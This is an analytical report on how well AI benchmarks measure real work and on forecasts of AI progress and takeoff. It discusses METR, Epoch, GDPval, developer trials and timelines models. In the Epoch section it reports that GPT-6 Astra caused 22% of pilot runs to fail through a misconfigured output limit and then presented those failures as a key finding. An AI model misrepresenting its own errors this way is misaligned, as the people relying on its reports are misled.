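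Witkin also criticizes METR's measurements of how long people take. He calculates that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, from people it found mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for finishing quickly. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

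Witkin expects errors in the human completion times to distort the growth rate too, because expertise saves more time on a long task than on a three-second one. That is a reasonable worry, but the effect would have to be very large to overturn the trend. If experts finished the longest tasks ten times faster than METR's contractors and the shortest ones no faster, horizons would have grown 330-fold from GPT-2 to o3 instead of 3,300-fold, and the doubling time would be about 40% longer. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by only 14%, although that check can't detect an error that grows with task length. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no information about AI's wider effects is much more plausible than his conclusion that it provides almost none at all.

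In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists features of real work that a better test would have to include. Real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. Employers have trouble judging human workers for the same reasons.

### Tasks with no answer key

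METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that need judgement, which Kinniment and colleagues chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, a model designs a new test for AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, which is to score philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

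METR rated test designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those by models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably the bar is a competent attempt, and a useful test has to be better than that, so models were still poor at designing tests but were improving. Two verbal grades are too few to show how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

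In an earlier test, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A benchmark can't test for this weakness because its writer has already chosen the measure of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

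When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR still based its judgement partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also gave the model a test of conceptual argument and an open-ended research task called Sunlight, which ends in a written report.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on tasks that employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. It also reports that people disagree about why. Real work may be harder for models, or employees may do the easy parts themselves and assign the awkward ones to models, which would make the assigned tasks harder than the average piece of work.

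### Would Epoch hire its own top-ranked models?

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do. In early 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the exercise to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

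For each task, Epoch wrote a rubric listing the requirements it would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard.

Some of the failures would worry an employer more than a score of 65% alone would. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a graphic too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's house style. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

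Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. Judging work as all or nothing also makes progress hard to see, as it did with arithmetic. A manager who counted only finished work would notice very little improvement until models met nearly every requirement.

Epoch's verdict also depends partly on how it maintains the test. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always show that models can't do the remaining tasks. The removal is more informative than the verdict because it shows that models became good enough at one task for Epoch to change how it works.

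### Two tests of paid work that disagree

Two attempts to measure AI on economically valuable work reached nearly opposite conclusions in 2025. One, OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals. The best models were approaching the professionals in quality, and performance was improving roughly linearly.

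The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole projects from freelance platforms. At its launch in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. The figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real work, so realism alone doesn't explain the difference. GDPval asks for a defined product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and supplies the source material. A freelance project may require a dozen files that fit together, and one bad file can ruin it. According to a reader who responded to Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The two benchmarks also set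 different standards. A model's work can be nearly as good as an expert's on average and still rarely be something a client would accept without changes.

The freelance scores soon rose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, highlights the model's "large and important gain" on the Remote Labor Index and thinks it shows that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. Other results from the same release support the critics. Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch's general index, but the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on two tests of office work in which a judge rates the product.

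### Developers who were slower with AI

A trial with people can measure whether AI saves them time, which a test of the model alone cannot. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they had known for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

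The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's tests, so the slowdown surprised many people. But a horizon compares a model with contractors who are new to the code, and these programmers knew their code extremely well. They also had to meet standards that a test suite doesn't cover. In METR's August 2025 follow-up, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the same kind of project. Its code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation, thin testing and untidy code. Even the versions that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average.

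METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, programmers from the first one | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it struggled to time people who had several AI agents running at once.

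The February update therefore limits the 19% finding to early 2025, but it doesn't provide a good number to replace it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers more by early 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) links to one alternative method, which uses transcripts of coding agents to estimate the time saved. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it does require a guess about how long the person would have taken without it.

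Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't prove that they work faster with it. The first group also liked using AI and was wrong about how the tools affected its speed.

### Counting coffee mugs, several times

Employers also need to know how often a model will fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains questions that most people can answer without expertise. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

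The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each question several times and counted a model as reliable on a group only if it kept getting the variants right. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest model charted in the paper scored 19%.

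With several tries, the top five could get a right answer in every group, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but don't use them reliably. This matters most when a system must complete many steps unsupervised, because one mistake can ruin the whole job.

These scores don't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where letting a model reason for longer helped much less than it did with text. Someone who uses a model only for written work will see fewer of these errors.

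### A proof is not a benchmark score

Kelly and colleagues open their paper by contrasting failures like these with mathematics. On 20 November 2026, four days before their paper came out, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

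This rules out some explanations for high scores. Claude can't have memorised the solution, because none existed, and Anthropic couldn't have tuned the model to the quirks of a test. If the rise in mathematics scores reflected only practice at exams, it would be hard to explain how the model produced new mathematics. Mowshowitz also reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

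It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis are easy to score. Mathematicians had stated the goal exactly, and a computer can check whether a proof reaches it. A failed attempt uses up only time and computing power. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of a hundred, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and a reliable checker can pick it out. A model with the same success rate would be useless for legal advice if a lawyer had to read 300 answers to find a good one, and dangerous if the client relied on the first answer.

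A proof shows the best a model can do with many attempts, while Epoch's office tasks and Google's simple questions show what somebody gets from an ordinary attempt. Both can accurately describe the same model. The difference between these results has little to do with how hard people find the work, as the mugs show. It doesn't separate tests from paid work either, since making software faster and finding security flaws are valuable jobs in which success is fairly easy to confirm. Rising scores are good evidence that models have become more useful for such work. They are much weaker evidence about choosing a research question or advising a client, where a bad answer can look like a good one for months.

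People can also make more work suitable for AI. A company can do this by writing precise requirements and automatic tests for its software, but writing them takes skill, and some of the judgement just happens earlier.

Mathematics still requires some judgement, however. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it is useful, and a long proof involves many choices between approaches before a checker can confirm the result. Claude must have made some of those choices well, and Alpöge made others. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz quotes this account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and it fits the rest of the evidence fairly well.

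## Does steady progress so far make an abrupt change unlikely?

Although several trends became steeper in 2024, language models have improved fairly steadily on most broad measures. This makes a sudden leap in ability less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against sudden consequences. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this distinction at length in late 2021, sometimes with Ajeya Cotra.

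### A worse version usually comes first

Christiano expects continuous progress because people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He argued that before any AI system could improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it in two hours, there would be one that needed two years to do the same. Yudkowsky agreed, but the two disagreed about how much earlier the slower system would arrive. If it arrives more than two years earlier, it finishes improving before the faster one exists, and the takeoff lasts years instead of hours.

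Christiano's rough guess was that the time needed would halve every year. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, so going from one to the other takes about 13 halvings, which would give the slow system a 13-year head start. But he based the guess on the current rate of progress in hardware and software. If the early self-improving systems make the halvings come faster, the head start would shrink by an unknown amount.

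He also expects investment to fill gaps, as in his account of AlphaGo, so a very large jump in a crowded field would surprise him. He presents both claims as descriptions of what typically happens, not as laws.

Yudkowsky replied that progress that looks smooth on a graph can have abrupt consequences. He said a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing, so the percentage could climb for years before the car had much economic effect. His main precedent is human evolution, in which our ancestors changed gradually but took over the planet once they could increase their own food supply instead of living off what the savanna provided.

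AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* questions whether human evolution is a precedent for an abrupt change in AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or industry, so our ancestors' long lack of progress in those fields isn't like the failure of a research programme that was aiming for it. If evolution had selected for science, there might have been mediocre scientists with chimpanzee-sized brains.

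Christiano proposed plotting something closer to what matters, such as how well AI can advance AI research without human help. He expected that graph to be smooth too. Such a graph would help a lot with prediction, but only if people also knew the level at which the large effects begin. Yudkowsky's car example shows how a forecaster can have an accurate graph and still not know that level.

### EfficientZero

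In November 2021 they argued about a real example, EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from about two hours of play. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero that learns for itself how a game works. MuZero improves its internal model of a game using only a few numbers per step, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares the next state it predicted with the one that followed, which gives it hundreds of numbers per step to learn from. An academic program called SPR already did something similar but lacked MuZero's tree search. EfficientZero combined SPR's approach with that search.

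EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, depending on the type of average. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores is a poor measure of the size of an advance, and that a better one is how much more practice the older program would need to catch up. MuZero had trained on 200 million frames of play and EfficientZero on 100,000, but these figures exaggerate the gap because MuZero had reached higher scores and wasn't designed to learn from so little. Gwern Branwen estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much practice as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher.

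Yudkowsky thought that a jump of this size, if real, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI. Christiano didn't find it very surprising. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next, and fourfold again with EfficientZero. The first two years averaged one and a half doublings a year. At that pace, a fourfold gain would take 16 months, so EfficientZero came about four months early. Even a tenfold gain would have come only about 15 months early.

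He also thought it was easy to make progress in the field. People had been working on this benchmark for only about two years, and just combining existing methods would have beaten the record. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard in 2020 and failed.

DeepMind's apparent lack of effort counts against his argument, though. The researcher Beth Barnes said the improvement seemed obvious and that people had been discussing it since about 2018. Richard Ngo, another participant, noted that DeepMind had put a lot of work into Atari games. If a rich laboratory can overlook an obvious improvement in a field it cares about, investment doesn't reliably lead to such improvements being made. Yudkowsky said that, in his view, the decisive advance in AI could come from a similarly neglected area, where few people had done much since a prototype two years earlier.

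Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. He expected anything close to transforming the world to have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021. A big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. One example would be this Atari method turning out to be crucial for robots.

EfficientZero is good evidence that neglected gaps exist, but little evidence about crowded fields. Language models are a better test of crowded fields, and no language model developer has left the others far behind.

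### Ten events in 38 trends

The history of other technologies gives a starting estimate of how likely an abrupt change is. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found that twelve of them, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity, meaning a clear break worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced these breaks. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in message speed.

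The 32% is an upper bound because AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, partly by asking the public for suggestions. The bound is rough, since the group studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed earlier breaks. The 32% is also the chance of finding a break anywhere in a record that may cover centuries. On average, there was about one break per thousand years of a trend, which would mean a 1% chance in a given decade.

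Large discontinuities, not all of them robust, appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. If AI is similar, jumps are more likely in single skills than in broad measures of usefulness, but six trends are too few to be confident of this.

One of the ten events supports both sides of the 2021 argument. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic put the record speed for carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record until one could fly the whole way. Then 16 years of improvement affected it all at once. This is the kind of abrupt consequence Yudkowsky meant. But anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated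 it, as Christiano would expect.

AI Impacts was not convinced by any of the arguments that AI is an exception to this estimate, but considers the question open. One argument is that AI will help to improve AI. The group answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate, but says that good quantitative evidence of an unusually strong loop would change its mind. METR's finding that AI probably causes most of Anthropic's current speed-up is a step toward such evidence, though it doesn't show that the loop will keep getting stronger. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing discontinuities.

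Measuring jumps in years of progress also works badly for a field that moves this fast. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress is about 33 doublings, so the longest time horizon would have to go from 27 hours to more than 30 million years in a single jump to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Two years of progress in a week would transform the field but wouldn't count. The low base rate of discontinuities is therefore not very reassuring about abrupt changes that would matter in AI.

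Trends can also change speed permanently. When researchers discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity began rising by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The 2024 change in the pace of language model progress looks more like this than like a single leap.

### The record of forecasts

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out the terms of a public bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano thought a bronze or silver was much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

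Christiano also wrote that if AI reached gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. If AI fell short, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

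After the gold-level scores of July 2025, Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. He had said in advance that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving wasn't crowded and had hardly any trend to extend. He had planned to raise his probability of a fast takeoff by 20 points if he lost, which seems like a large increase given those limits.

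Most other forecasters did no better. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some experts in the relevant fields and some "superforecasters", who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four AI tests.

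| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, gold level | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times the superforecasters'. The experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the real amount.

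Forecasters have also expected too much from AI. By August 2025, several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

He later reversed this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) puts the probability for the end of 2028 at just under 30%. New models had beaten his expectations several times in a row. On two large software projects, his set-up had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, although the code was low quality.

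Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 became outdated even faster. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised that figure because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. Cotra also noted that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

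### Did AI jump, or was the forecaster wrong?

A surprising result may come from a jump in AI capabilities, a poor forecast or a measurement error. Comparing the result with both a simple extrapolation and people's expectations helps to tell these apart.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The result shows that people often do worse when they depart from a trend, so we should be cautious about inferring a jump in progress from their surprise. It doesn't prove that the AI results were on trend, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, not only those about AI.

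Cotra used a trend, and the new estimate was still well above it. But the lower end of METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 would mean almost no growth since the previous model, so nobody can say how much of the February surprise was real.

Greenblatt mostly misjudged which tasks would improve. He had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks they are about 20 times as long, and could be over 100 times. An AI system can write tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until the tests pass, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. Its judgement on work that is harder to check has improved much more slowly. A forecaster would probably see a jump in big software projects but might see very little change in research judgement.

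Forecasts can also shift when the pace of AI progress hasn't. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and its developers say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Over the same months, the main measures of AI progress kept rising without any comparable swing.

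Most of the surprise since 2022 therefore looks like forecasting error. The Olympiad result is harder to judge because there was no good trend to compare it with.

### Why growth might be faster than exponential

In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than this, with each doubling taking less time than the last. They reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. No finite time horizon would then describe it, so the curve must go to infinity at some point.

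Kokotajlo's toy model shows how this could happen without a leap in ability. Suppose a person working on a task makes one unit of progress an hour. An AI system starts one unit ahead because it works so fast, but then progresses more slowly. If it makes 0.5 units of progress an hour, the person catches up after two hours. At 0.8 units, this takes five hours, and at 0.9, ten. At 1.0, the person never catches up. Even if the AI system's rate improves by the same small amount each year, the time horizon, which is the time the person takes to catch up, will go from ten hours to infinity in the last step.

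In a discussion on the AI Futures Project site, a reader with a background in physics objected that an infinite time horizon makes no sense for a finite machine. Chess programs became better than people long ago and still have finite ratings. The reader thought a horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, since nobody spends more than ten years of a career writing software, and expected the exponential trend to continue well past that point.

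The objection is right about ability but not about time horizons, which compare AI with people. An infinite horizon means only that extra time no longer helps people catch up. Still, the argument doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend. Kokotajlo agreed that it would be reasonable to keep the exponential trend and use a lower threshold for superhuman coding.

Small differences in the assumed bend have very large effects later. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

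| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 months | 40 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 18 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 20% shorter | 13 months | 18 months | 20 months |

After five doublings, the first three rows differ by at most four months. Time horizons are so imprecise that it would be hard to distinguish these rows using the data, even though one reaches infinity in a little over three years and another never does.

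The AI Futures Model has a setting with a similar effect, though it applies to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) instead of months. METR reports that changing this setting alone moves the first "automated coder", a system that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff, from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's other settings, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, exponential growth gave a date of 2030.

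The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of the bend. Kokotajlo considered this plausible but unlikely, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too, and the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to them. He thought the spread of reinforcement learning was a better explanation. Greenblatt believes growth is already faster than exponential on software tasks that are easy to check. He bases this on a handful of impressive projects, which show that AI can do very long tasks but are much weaker evidence that growth is faster than exponential.

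### Forecasts that don't depend on the bend

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had conceded that disagreement about this assumption could lead to vastly different predictions, and it had added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these figures, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed in about 21 months, reaching that level in the first half of 2028.

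All the methods gave similar dates, which the developers found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. The estimates of the speed-up also rely partly on surveys of AI company staff, and METR's early trial found that programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

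Thomas Kwa's much simpler model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses no time horizons and has no built-in bend in the trend. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows, never quite reaching 100%. People do the rest and are the bottleneck. If AI does half the tasks, people can focus on the other half and finish the work twice as fast. If it does 99%, they can finish 100 times as fast, although research output rises by less because experiments also need computing power.

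The model's median date for 99% automation is late 2032. Slower gains from more capable models or faster exhaustion of easy improvements would delay it, but Kwa thinks both would have to be quite severe to push it beyond 2036. Although the model has no built-in jumps and its assumptions are deliberately conservative in several respects, most simulations end with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa would have liked to test the model against earlier years, but AI contributed so little to AI research before 2025 that data from those years probably can't establish whether the model is right.
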